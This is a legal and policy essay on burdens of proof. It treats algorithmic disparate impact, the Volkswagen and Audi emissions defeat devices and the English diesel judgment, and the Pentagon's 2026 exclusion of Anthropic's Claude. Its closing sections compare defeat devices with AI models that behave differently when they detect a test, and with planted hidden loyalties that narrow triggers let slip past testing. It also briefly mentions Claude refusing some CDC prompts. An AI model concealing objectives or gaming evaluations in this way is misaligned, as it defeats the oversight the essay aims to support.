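For now the opinion binds only federal officials. It leaves Title VII unchanged and workers can still sue, as *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes. A later administration could also withdraw the opinion. The states have their own laws, and fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). New Jersey's attorney general had already published guidance in January 2025 on how the state's Law Against Discrimination applies to algorithms. *What Constitutes a Less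 Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) lists that guidance among the official statements that instruct firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives as they develop their models. State laws do not depend on how the federal government interprets Title VII, but they would be at risk if the courts accepted the constitutional argument, because the guarantee of equal protection also binds the states.

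### Two models that do the same job

Computer scientists have found that a prediction problem almost always has many models that are equally accurate overall but get different people wrong, which they call *model multiplicity*. Developers' choices of data, features and training method lead to some of these models and away from others. Because the models get different people wrong, their errors can also fall differently on different groups. Employers used to defend a biased test by saying that a fairer one would be less accurate. For algorithms, this defence often relies on the common but mistaken assumption that a prediction problem has one best solution, and that any departure from it must make the predictions worse.

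Suppose a large landlord uses a model to predict which applicants will fall behind on their rent. A thousand people apply from each of two ethnic groups, and suppose for now that somebody knows how each of them would have behaved as a tenant.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from the first group | 600 | 590 |
| Approved from the second group | 420 | 500 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.85 |
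| Approved tenants who fall behind | 51 of 1,020 (5.0%) | 56 of 1,090 (5.1%) |

The landlord uses model A, which its supplier built first. If it has 800 flats to fill, it can expect 40 of its tenants to fall behind on rent under model A and 41 under model B. Switching to model B would mean about one more tenant falling behind, but the second group would get 80 more approvals and the first group 10 fewer.

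The two ratios lie on either side of 0.80, the threshold in federal agencies' 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. Under this "four-fifths" rule of thumb, the agencies generally treat a lower ratio as a sign of adverse impact. But the rule is not the legal test, even in employment, and a landlord could not safely rely on it. If a model approved six of ten applicants from one group and four of ten from the other, the ratio would be 0.67, but with so few applicants it would be almost no evidence of adverse impact. Model B has a higher ratio, 0.85, but with a thousand applicants in each group, its gap in approval rates would hardly ever arise by chance. A court could still ask the landlord to justify model B, and somebody might find a less discriminatory model.

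Whether model B is a legal alternative depends on how strictly a court reads "equally effective". Black and colleagues read the existing authorities as allowing an alternative that is slightly less effective or costs somewhat more. A judge who took that view would probably accept one extra bad tenant in 800. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's wording, the landlord could argue that model B, at 5.1%, is not as effective as a model at 5.0%.

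### Who should look for model B

A rejected applicant has little hope of finding model B, because she sees only the decision in her own case. To build a rival model, she would need the records of thousands of other tenants, an expert, and some computing power. The landlord's supplier already has the records and routinely tries out many versions of the model. But it is unlikely to find model B by accident, because it compares the versions for accuracy and has no reason to compare them for anything else.

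Black and colleagues therefore argue that firms should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before putting their own into use. A firm whose model has a disparate impact would have to show that it made this search as part of its business justification. They also want regulators to require such searches as part of building a model. No court has yet ruled on such a duty, but it has some support in existing law. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers who validate a test should already make "a reasonable effort" to learn of alternatives with less adverse impact, and courts in the *Lorillard* line of cases demanded more.

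The cost comparison in Hay and Spier's model supports the same conclusion. Suppose the supplier could try a hundred versions for $5,000, an expert would charge the applicant $200,000, and a better model exists in half of all cases. On average, making the applicant prove that it exists would cost $100,000, while making the landlord show its search would cost $2,500. Putting the burden on the applicant would be cheaper only if a better model existed in fewer than one case in forty.

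HUD's worry about proving a negative is a fair objection to *Lorillard*, which required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. The objection is weaker against a duty to search, because a landlord can meet that duty by showing which versions its supplier tried, how the supplier compared them and why it stopped searching.

A harder objection is that the search itself may be unlawful, because to prefer model B the landlord has to look at approvals by ethnic group and let them influence its choice. Black and colleagues think this should be lawful if the developer uses the group data only to test finished models, not to train them. The Office of Legal Counsel disagrees, arguing that adopting even a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if the purpose is to change the racial balance. In the New Haven case, the Supreme Court objected to the city discarding results people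 had already earned, but it left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone. Under that reasoning, a landlord that chooses model B before anyone applies seems less exposed to liability than one that switches after seeing who got a flat.

Firms have other reasons not to search for a less discriminatory model. A search leaves records, and a claimant who obtains them may find a model that the firm considered and rejected. The federal agencies that used to bring these cases have also stopped. According to Bloomberg Government, the June opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias. A firm that never searches has no record of a rejected model, and it may never face consequences for not searching as long as the claimant has to find the alternative.

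### What counts as a better model

Laufer and colleagues show how easily the applicant's expert could cheat. Suppose a rule approves only the people in the landlord's old records who paid the rent, but approves every new applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the new applicants, yet it is useless because it screens none of them. No judge would accept this rule, but it shows that measured accuracy and measured disparity alone cannot define a better model. A sufficiently flexible model can memorise its data, and no clear line separates this absurd rule from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on the cases it has seen and badly on new ones.

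Developers normally guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they have held back. In a lawsuit, the claimant's expert may already have seen all the data, leaving none for such a test. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller disparity. A court can usually compare two models of the same type on the same data. But if the landlord uses a simple formula and the expert offers a huge neural network, the judge has to ask whether the network would do as well next year.

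Model B's accuracy is also harder to establish than it appears from the table. The landlord sees how people pay only if it accepts them as tenants, so it has no payment records for the 80 or more people whom model B approves and model A rejected. Even with complete records, about a thousand approved tenants are too few to tell 5.0% from 5.1%. If the two sets of tenants were separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly two percentage points. The overlap between them reduces that margin but doesn't eliminate it, so an applicant who must prove that model B is equally accurate can fail even when it is.

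Hindsight creates a different unfairness, to the firm. Suppose the firm's tests cannot separate two models, so it picks one at random, and a year of real applications then shows that the other would have had the smaller gap. An expert who can use that year's data will always have an advantage over the firm, which had to choose without it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court deciding whether the firm did something wrong should use the data available before the model went into use. The court may want to use the later data as well when it decides what the firm should do from now on.

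### When a search has gone far enough

A landlord might still argue that accuracy requires some disparity. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. One version of their measure is the share of good applicants a model approves minus the share of bad applicants it approves, so a perfect model scores 1.

Suppose that 800 of the first group and 700 of the second would pay their rent. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, and so it would have a disparity of ten percentage points. The cheapest way to remove the disparity is to turn away 100 good applicants from the first group. The model then approves 1,400 of the 1,500 good applicants and none of the bad ones, and scores

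1,400/1,500 − 0/500 = 0.93.

So a firm has to give up some accuracy for equal approval rates only if its model already scores more than 0.93. Model A approves 969 good applicants and 51 bad ones, which gives

969/1,500 − 51/500 = 0.54.

Model B scores 0.58. Both are far below the point at which fairness must reduce performance. The calculation assumes that someone knows how every applicant would turn out. It shows only that some rule could do better, not that any real model can reach a score of 0.93 or even equal approval rates at 0.54. Black and colleagues point out that a very accurate model has few errors to redistribute, which leaves a search less room for improvement.

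Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large class of problems with no known efficient general method. They also prove that a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. If the law ignores tiny improvements, the difficulty of finding the very best model gives such a firm little excuse.

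They also tried searches on real data, including one set of tests in which models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers retrained each type of model up to 100 times on random samples of the same data, kept the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on a separate set of people, and checked it on a third set. For decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points, with no statistically clear loss of accuracy. For random forests, which combine many such trees, it fell by only one point, and accuracy slightly improved. For logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, it fell by 1.7 points, with some loss of accuracy. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was small to begin with, no method made a reliable difference. The search methods were crude, and the gains were modest compared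 with the one in the landlord example.

Some elementary probability can help a firm decide when to stop. If each version is a random draw from the same process, the chance that the next one will beat all of the first hundred is 1 in 101. The chance that those hundred include at least one of the best 3% is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A supplier could give a court these figures as evidence that further searching of the same kind would waste money, but they do not cover other kinds of model. Testing a hundred versions that all use the applicant's postcode reveals little about what would happen if it were left out, so a court would have to consider the range of models the supplier tried as well as how long it searched.

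The figures also don't account for measurement error, which turned out to be large. In the random-forest searches, the model that looked fairest in testing was actually the fairest of the group only 37% of the time. An honest firm will therefore often reject a model that would have done better, and Laufer and colleagues warn against penalising firms for that. Such a penalty would give firms another reason not to search.

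### What an outsider can prove

All of this assumes that someone has established the disparity. Suppose a tenants' group persuades 50 applicants from each ethnic group to share their results, and model A has approved 30 and 21 of them. These approval rates, 60% and 42%, match the full data. But if the model treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, above the 5% that statisticians conventionally allow. With the landlord's full records, the tenants' group could rule out chance. The volunteers may also be atypical, since people with a grievance are more likely to come forward.

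Many scholars blame the technology for such difficulties. Ifeoma Ajunwa argues that opaque algorithms and trade secrets obstruct claimants, and Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that disparate impact doctrine was "a poor fit" for decisions driven by data. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler 2026), which cites both, argues that this is backwards. A hiring manager's reasoning is also opaque, and nobody can rerun the manager's decision with a different name on the application. Courts developed disparate impact doctrine to judge such decisions by their results.

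Their best evidence is the trouble claimants have had challenging human decisions. Women who sued Walmart on behalf of about 1.5 million employees failed in 2011 because the Supreme Court found no common practice among thousands of managers who had each used their own judgment. An algorithm, by contrast, is a single practice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who was rejected for more than a hundred jobs he had applied for through Workday's software sued the company. In 2025 a federal court called Workday's AI recommendation system a "unified policy" and let the case proceed provisionally as a collective action.

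Kim and Eisler are persuasive about the opening stage of a case, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but less persuasive about business necessity. They expect a firm to struggle to show necessity if its own engineers cannot explain the model. But employers usually justify a hiring test with statistics showing that it measures abilities relevant to the job, and a model can pass such a check without anyone understanding how it works. If the Office of Legal Counsel's view prevailed, the firm would have to show even less.

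Kim and Eisler agree with the critics that few claimants reach court, and attribute this to missing information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm rejected them, and those who do know cannot see its results for other applicants. Kim and Eisler propose that employers, landlords and lenders report their algorithms' results by group, and that regulators have a right to those totals without seeing the source code. They would also let civil rights groups submit applications from invented people, as testers have long done with landlords and estate agents.

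Testers could use invented applicants to show that model A favours one group, but this would not help anyone find model B. Invented tenants never pay or miss rent, so the data needed to measure accuracy would still have to come from the landlord. The method also works only if the model treats invented applicants as it treats real ones. That is a reasonable assumption about a landlord's scoring formula, but not about software that can detect a test.

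## Emissions software that behaves differently under test

From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect an official emissions test. The cars kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health, within the legal limit during a test but emitted far more on the road. The legal term for software or hardware that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside the test is *defeat device*. Few cases are closer to a dispute over a hidden objective, because the cars passed their tests and the company offered innocent explanations when somebody noticed odd readings. Regulators did not get the true explanation for more than a year.

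### How the software came to light

In a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department in 2017, Volkswagen described how its employees had evaded American emissions tests. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, and their supervisors realised that they could not build one that would both meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Regulators test cars on a dynamometer, a set of laboratory rollers, following a published pattern of speeds, so the engineers wrote software that recognised the pattern. When the software detected a test, it ran the emission controls in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise it weakened them so much that a car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught.

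A manufacturer cannot sell a car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own. The application has to describe and justify every device that adjusts the emission controls. Volkswagen got its certificates after employees explained its technology in detail but left out the software that detected tests.

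In 2012 parts were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They made the cars start in road mode instead and added a check for steering wheel movement, since the wheel stays still during a dynamometer test. Employees told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

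Outsiders found the gap between road and laboratory emissions by measuring it. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three diesel cars around California with portable equipment, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and the third mostly stayed within it. In the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, the first two emitted about half the limit and a little over a third of it, respectively. The laboratory test includes a cold start, after which engines usually emit more, while the road tests used warm engines, so emissions should have been lower on the road.

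These results did not prove that the cars had a defeat device. The researchers confined their conclusions to the three cars, and they found that emissions varied a good deal with the driving, from highest on hills to lowest on flat motorways. On a long trip, one of the two high-emitting cars met the limit while cruising on level stretches. Driving conditions could therefore plausibly explain the results. After learning of them in March 2014, Volkswagen supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. CARB did more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and in October 2014 Volkswagen employees told it that driving patterns and technical issues explained the gap.

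In the summer of 2015 the regulators threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. Volkswagen supervisors asked for a briefing, and on 18 August they approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that would keep the software secret, hoping to get the models approved. At the meeting an employee disobeyed and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September.

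On 18 September, EPA issued a public notice accusing Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency announced a week later that it would screen for defeat devices in its routine checks. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

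The threat to withhold certificates shifted the consequences of having no explanation onto Volkswagen. The company had been able to keep selling cars while the question stayed open, but now it risked being unable to sell a year's models. It is unclear how much the threat contributed to the confession, because the supervisors responded by planning more concealment, and the truth came from one person who knew it and disobeyed them.

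### An assurance that nobody checked

CARB applied the same pressure over the larger, three-litre engines built by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, but without success. In January 2015 it told Volkswagen that it would not certify the 2016 versions until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

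Audi's software injected less urea solution, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, when a car was not being tested. Using less of it allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services. In November 2015 the EPA accused Audi of using this device, and Volkswagen denied the same day that any software altered emissions "in a forbidden manner". Later that month Audi admitted that the cars had at least three devices it had never disclosed, and accepted under questioning that one was a defeat device. By July 2016 it had accepted that parts of two of them were defeat devices.

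CARB had put only a burden of production on Audi, and a presentation was enough to meet it. CARB could compare the company's explanations for the smaller engines with independent road measurements, but for the larger ones it relied on what Audi's employees told it. Powell's light burden in *Burdine* presupposed a way to test the stated reason, and CARB did not use one before granting the approval.

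As Volkswagen prepared to admit to the device, its American lawyers drafted an instruction to preserve all records on diesel emissions. Some employees in Germany deleted files before the instruction reached them, and asked an outside engineering firm to do the same. This is the problem of the missing score sheets on a larger scale, and a reason for a regulator to demand the records at approval instead of waiting for a dispute.

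### The American rule

The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* defines a defeat device mainly by its effect, so nobody has to show that the designers were thinking about the test. Most modern cars have many devices that sense something, such as temperature or engine speed, in order to adjust the emission controls. Such a device is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, unless an exception applies.

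There are four exceptions:

- The official test cycles substantially include the conditions in question.
- The device is necessary to protect the vehicle against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device keeps an emergency vehicle, such as an ambulance, from losing power.

Engineers need some latitude of this kind because emission controls can conflict with one another and with the engine. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (Cockerill, 2026), an English judgment on diesel cars, gives the example of exhaust recirculation. Sending part of the exhaust back into the engine lowers the combustion temperature, which reduces nitrogen oxide, but it also generally makes the engine less efficient and increases soot and carbon dioxide. A manufacturer might therefore have an honest reason to cut back recirculation in some conditions.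 Audi's aim of making room for luggage is not among the reasons on the American list.

Section 86.1809-12 of the regulations bans defeat devices and allows EPA to test any vehicle in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect, not just in the published test cycle. The manufacturer's burden of proof then depends on what EPA finds. The strictest provisions cover tests between 25°F and 68°F (−4°C and 20°C). EPA sets a guideline for temperatures in this range by drawing a straight line between the emission limits at its two ends.

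Suppose the limit for carbon monoxide is 10 grams per mile in the cold and 4 grams at 68°F. (These numbers are invented.) Halfway between the two temperatures, the guideline is 7 grams.

| Carbon monoxide at about 46°F | What follows |
|---|---|
| 6 grams per mile | The car is within the guideline. |
| 8 grams per mile | EPA may investigate the design. |
| 11 grams per mile | EPA treats the car as having a defeat device, without further investigation. |

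Engines are harder to keep clean when they are cold, so a car that emits more on a mild day than the law allows near freezing calls for an explanation. For carbon monoxide, the manufacturer has no opportunity to explain such a result. For certain other pollutants, including a combined measure of organic gases and nitrogen oxides, exceeding the cold limit creates a rebuttable presumption that the car has a defeat device, and the manufacturer must give EPA satisfactory evidence that something else caused the result.

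If EPA investigates a design, the manufacturer must show, again to EPA's satisfaction, that the design contains no strategy that *unnecessarily* makes the emissions controls less effective in normal use than in the official tests. On request, the manufacturer must explain its test programmes, its on-board algorithms and its calibrations, which are the settings that determine when the software does what. The explanation must cover how the car operates both during and outside the test.

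The manufacturer bears a burden of persuasion, which is much heavier than the burden American employers bear under *McDonnell Douglas*. The word "unnecessarily" also adds something like the business-necessity stage of a disparate impact case, since a manufacturer can defend a weaker setting by showing why the engine needs it.

Under the present text, Thompson and colleagues' road measurements would have led only to an investigation, even for emissions 35 times the limit, because they were not the kind of cool-weather test that leads to an automatic finding or a presumption. The investigation would still have required Volkswagen to explain its algorithms, and checking the explanation against the code could have shown if it was false.

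The government needed much stronger evidence to convict Volkswagen than to withhold a certificate. In its plea, the company accepted that the agreed facts proved the charges beyond reasonable doubt. In August 2015, before the employee spoke up, the regulators probably could not have met that standard, but they could still refuse to certify the new cars.

### The English judgment of July 2026

About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars have brought claims in England against sixteen manufacturers. Cockerill tried some of the main questions using sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, and gave her judgment on 10 July 2026. The owners alleged that these cars contained about 40 devices, all different from Volkswagen's. They said that only about seven recognised the test, and that the rest made the emission controls work well in test conditions and less well elsewhere.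 Some engines, for instance, performed best within a temperature range that included the test's.

Both sides took extreme positions. Under the owners' argument, a device was illegal even if it reduced exhaust recirculation by only a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment or two, at −10°C, so practically every diesel car of the period would have contained a defeat device. Some manufacturers' argument would have allowed a company whose cars passed the test to do more or less as it liked on the road.

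The EU regulation that governed these cars defines a defeat device in much the same words as the American one. The device senses some condition "for the purpose of" adjusting the emission controls, and makes them less effective in normal use. But Cockerill read this purpose more narrowly. According to the High Court's official summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a device must sense something about the test and objectively operate with the purpose of making the controls work better when it senses a test, and there must be an intention to make them work differently under test. It was not enough for the owners to show that the controls worked less well on the road. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test limits outside the test.

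Most of the allegations failed under this definition, but two devices met it. A later ruling in the same litigation, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (Constable, 2026), summarises how Cockerill inferred the devices' purpose.

The Mercedes device controlled the temperature of the engine's coolant. It operated in the air temperatures, oil temperatures and air pressures of the official test, and in the test's temperature range a timer let it run slightly longer than the test lasted. Mercedes's expert could not give a credible explanation, few documents were available, and the German vehicle authority had made findings about the device. Mercedes later removed it with a software update. Under *Reeves*, American juries may reason similarly about employers.

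Peugeot-Citroën had a better explanation. Its device split the main injection of fuel in two, chiefly to reduce noise and soot, and Cockerill accepted that this was its primary purpose. But the device switched on only when seven main conditions were met, and all of them coincided with the most demanding part of the test's motorway phase. A timer then limited how long it ran. In the road tests it ran for just one second. She concluded that its design gave the best results in the official test, and that it was a defeat device despite its genuine purpose. Similarly, Justice Thomas thinks that in discrimination cases a lawful motive should not protect an employer that also had an unlawful one.

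Cockerill also concluded that, under a broader definition, the owners would have to prove that each device made the controls less effective. *Desktop analysis*, in which experts work out a device's effect on paper, would usually not prove this without test data. Tests were also hard to interpret, and no method of isolating one setting's effect on nitrogen oxides was entirely satisfactory. The manufacturers would have to prove any exception. They could rely on engine damage only if the risk was immediate and created a specific hazard while somebody was driving.

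She also held that "normal" driving conditions meant common ones, with temperatures from 3°C to 30°C, altitudes up to about 600 metres, and an engine running at no more than 95% of its range. A device that operated only outside these conditions would be lawful even under the broader definition.

According to Constable's ruling, 12 of the 32 alleged devices in the Mercedes, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan cars would have been illegal under the broader definition. By the owners' count, that would have put a defeat device in 12 of the 20 sample cars. The definition therefore accounts for a good part of the manufacturers' success, but the other 20 allegations would have failed under either definition, some because the owners had not proved a loss of effectiveness.

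The English and American burdens of proof differ partly because the proceedings differ. EPA decides whether a company may sell a new car, and the company has to satisfy it. The English owners are suing for money years after they bought their cars, so they start with a claimant's usual burden. The burdens match only on the exceptions, where in both countries the manufacturer, which holds the engineering records, has to prove that the engine needed protection.

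### The EU court's broader reading

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the same definition with more attention to effects. In three rulings in July 2022, it considered Volkswagen software that allowed full exhaust recirculation only between 15°C and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. The court treated the software as a defeat device, even though it did not have to recognise a test, because Europeans ordinarily drive in weather colder than 15°C. It also ruled that manufacturers could not use engine protection to justify a device that would have to operate for most of the year. On Cockerill's reading, the owners of such a car would also have to prove that the software's purpose was to improve the car's test results.

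English courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after Brexit took effect, and one question at the trial was whether they should. The owners' lawyers argue that Cockerill departed significantly from established EU case law, according to Global Legal Post's *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in ‘behemoth’ diesel emissions litigation*.

The difference between judging by effects and judging by purpose matters most for the kind of evidence that exposed Volkswagen. The ICCT later set nitrogen oxide thresholds, based on how engines should behave, above which it considered a defeat device likely. Between 77% and 100% of the European tests and vehicle averages it reviewed exceeded the threshold. Such results are strong evidence against a car if effects count, but if purpose counts, they are only a reason to examine the software, and the owner still has to find out what its designers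 meant it to do.

The English position could change on appeal. Constable accepted in August 2026 that the owners intended to appeal, and Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals over the allegations that succeeded. A trial on damages was due to begin on 26 October. Constable kept that date for Mercedes but put the other manufacturers' cases on hold. He thought the Mercedes trial could still settle questions of principle for the others, such as whether buyers can claim for distress.

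### How far the comparison with AI holds

People wrote the software in these cars, and experts for the English trial could read it. They examined the code, restored earlier versions of it, and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road. They could list the conditions that switched on the Peugeot-Citroën device and compare the Mercedes timer with the length of the test. Nobody can yet read through an AI model's weights and point to a goal or to the condition that triggers it. Test conditions are also much harder to list for a model. A driving cycle is a fixed pattern of speeds, while almost any detail of a prompt might lead a model to treat a conversation as a test.

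But readable code settled less than one might expect. The experts in the English case wrote more than 10,000 pages of reports and still could not cleanly isolate the effect of a single setting. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen measured the same gas inside and outside the laboratory, without having read the code that controlled the cars' emissions. An investigator could similarly compare a model's answers in tests with its answers in real use, which would at least show whether there was a difference to explain.

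With an AI system, it is hard to know what to measure. Thompson and colleagues had a gas analyser to measure emissions and a legal limit in grams per mile to compare them with. Someone who suspects a chatbot of favouring a particular company can count how often it recommends that company's products, but someone who suspects only that it favours somebody doesn't know which recommendations to count. EPA can make an automatic finding from one test result because the limit was already set. A similar series of escalating triggers for AI would need its own thresholds.

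Pressure may also work less well on an AI developer than it did on Volkswagen. Volkswagen's employees knew why the readings differed, so regulators could reasonably refuse to certify new cars until someone told them. If an AI developer has planted a secret loyalty, someone there presumably knows about it and might come forward, but if the objective arose in training, there may be no one who knows about it and no document that reveals it. An innocent carmaker can hand over its algorithms and calibrations for engineers to check against the car. An AI developer has nothing comparable to hand over, so a burden that only delays an honest carmaker could keep an honest AI developer off the market indefinitely.

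Cockerill's definition is also hard to apply to an objective that nobody planned. Suppose a chatbot gives fair product advice when a prompt looks like a test but otherwise favours its developer's products, which nobody at the developer intended. It does this because graders penalised favouritism only in test-like conversations. A judge might still infer a purpose from how closely the behaviour followed the tests, as Cockerill did from the Mercedes timer. But Cockerill could infer what the timer's designers intended, whereas nobody designed the chatbot to behave this way.

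The American definition avoids that problem because it covers a weakness in normal use whatever its origin. But it could easily cover too much if applied to AI. Models respond to small differences in wording, so a patient investigator would find some difference between tests and real use in every model, just as the English owners' argument would have meant that almost every diesel car had a defeat device. EPA can exclude harmless differences by asking whether the engine needs them, and engineers know fairly well what an engine needs. Nobody knows as well which differences in behaviour a language model needs.

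## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude and two rulings on intent

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and began removing Claude from its systems. One of the Pentagon's worries was that Anthropic might give Claude a hidden objective. Nobody had found one, but Anthropic could not prove that it would never add one. Two courts reviewed the designation on largely the same facts. A judge in California held that the government needed some reason to think Anthropic would tamper with its models, while an appeals court in Washington held that Anthropic's motives did not matter.

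The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered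 every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress wrote the first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it feared in 2010 that the globalisation of the computer industry had left military systems open to attack. This section allows the Secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines the risk similarly, but its list of verbs ends with "manipulate" instead of "subvert".

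A company excluded under the 2018 Act can take its case straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March, one in Washington over section 4713 and one in California over section 3252. In the California case, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic in her final decision on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September.

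### What Anthropic could do to Claude

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

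During the lawsuit, the government stopped pressing its claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that once it hands over a model, it cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic has to train a replacement to update it. The government offered nothing to contradict this. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

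The remaining concern was that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before delivering it. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new version on prompts that resemble its intended uses, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. The government gave Lin no evidence that these tests would miss tampering. It had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions and did not claim to have found any.

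Lin's conclusion about the tests depends on the evidence the two sides gave her. Experiments with planted loyalties, including Lamerton and Roger's, show that a behaviour with a narrow trigger can escape tests of this general kind. The government could have cited such research to question the Pentagon's own testing, but it would have cast the same doubt on every other supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only difference the government could point to was "trust". It said it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, because the company had criticised the Pentagon's views on AI and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

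### Lin's answer: ability is not enough

Many suppliers of military software could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, so they would all be supply chain risks if ability were enough. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and found that openly insisting on contract terms was unrelated to the conduct Congress had in mind.

When a court reviews an agency's decision, the challenger bears the burden of persuasion, and the judge asks only whether the evidence allowed the agency to decide as it did. Judges defer to the government even more on national security. Lin took the government's expertise into account, but found that even the greatest deference could not make up for the government's lack of an "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

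The government had inferred that a company that fought this hard over its restrictions might turn to sabotage if it lost the negotiation. It cited Anthropic's public statements and a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The executive took no further action, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The government also repeatedly cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, its best example of Anthropic's choices interfering with official work. However, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nothing suggested that anyone had caused it maliciously.

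The government's conduct also made its fear hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which made little sense if he thought the company might sabotage it. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

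### Proving retaliation

Anthropic also claimed that the government had punished it for speaking, which the First Amendment forbids. Courts have an order of proof for such claims. The claimant first has to show three things:

1. It engaged in speech or other activity that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

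If the claimant succeeds, the government must prove that it *would* have done the same thing without the wish to retaliate, not just that it *could* have. This burden is a good deal heavier than that of an employer facing a discrimination claim under *McDonnell Douglas*, who only has to produce evidence of a lawful reason.

Anthropic had unusually direct evidence of the government's motive. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because it was using the negotiations for public relations. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech.

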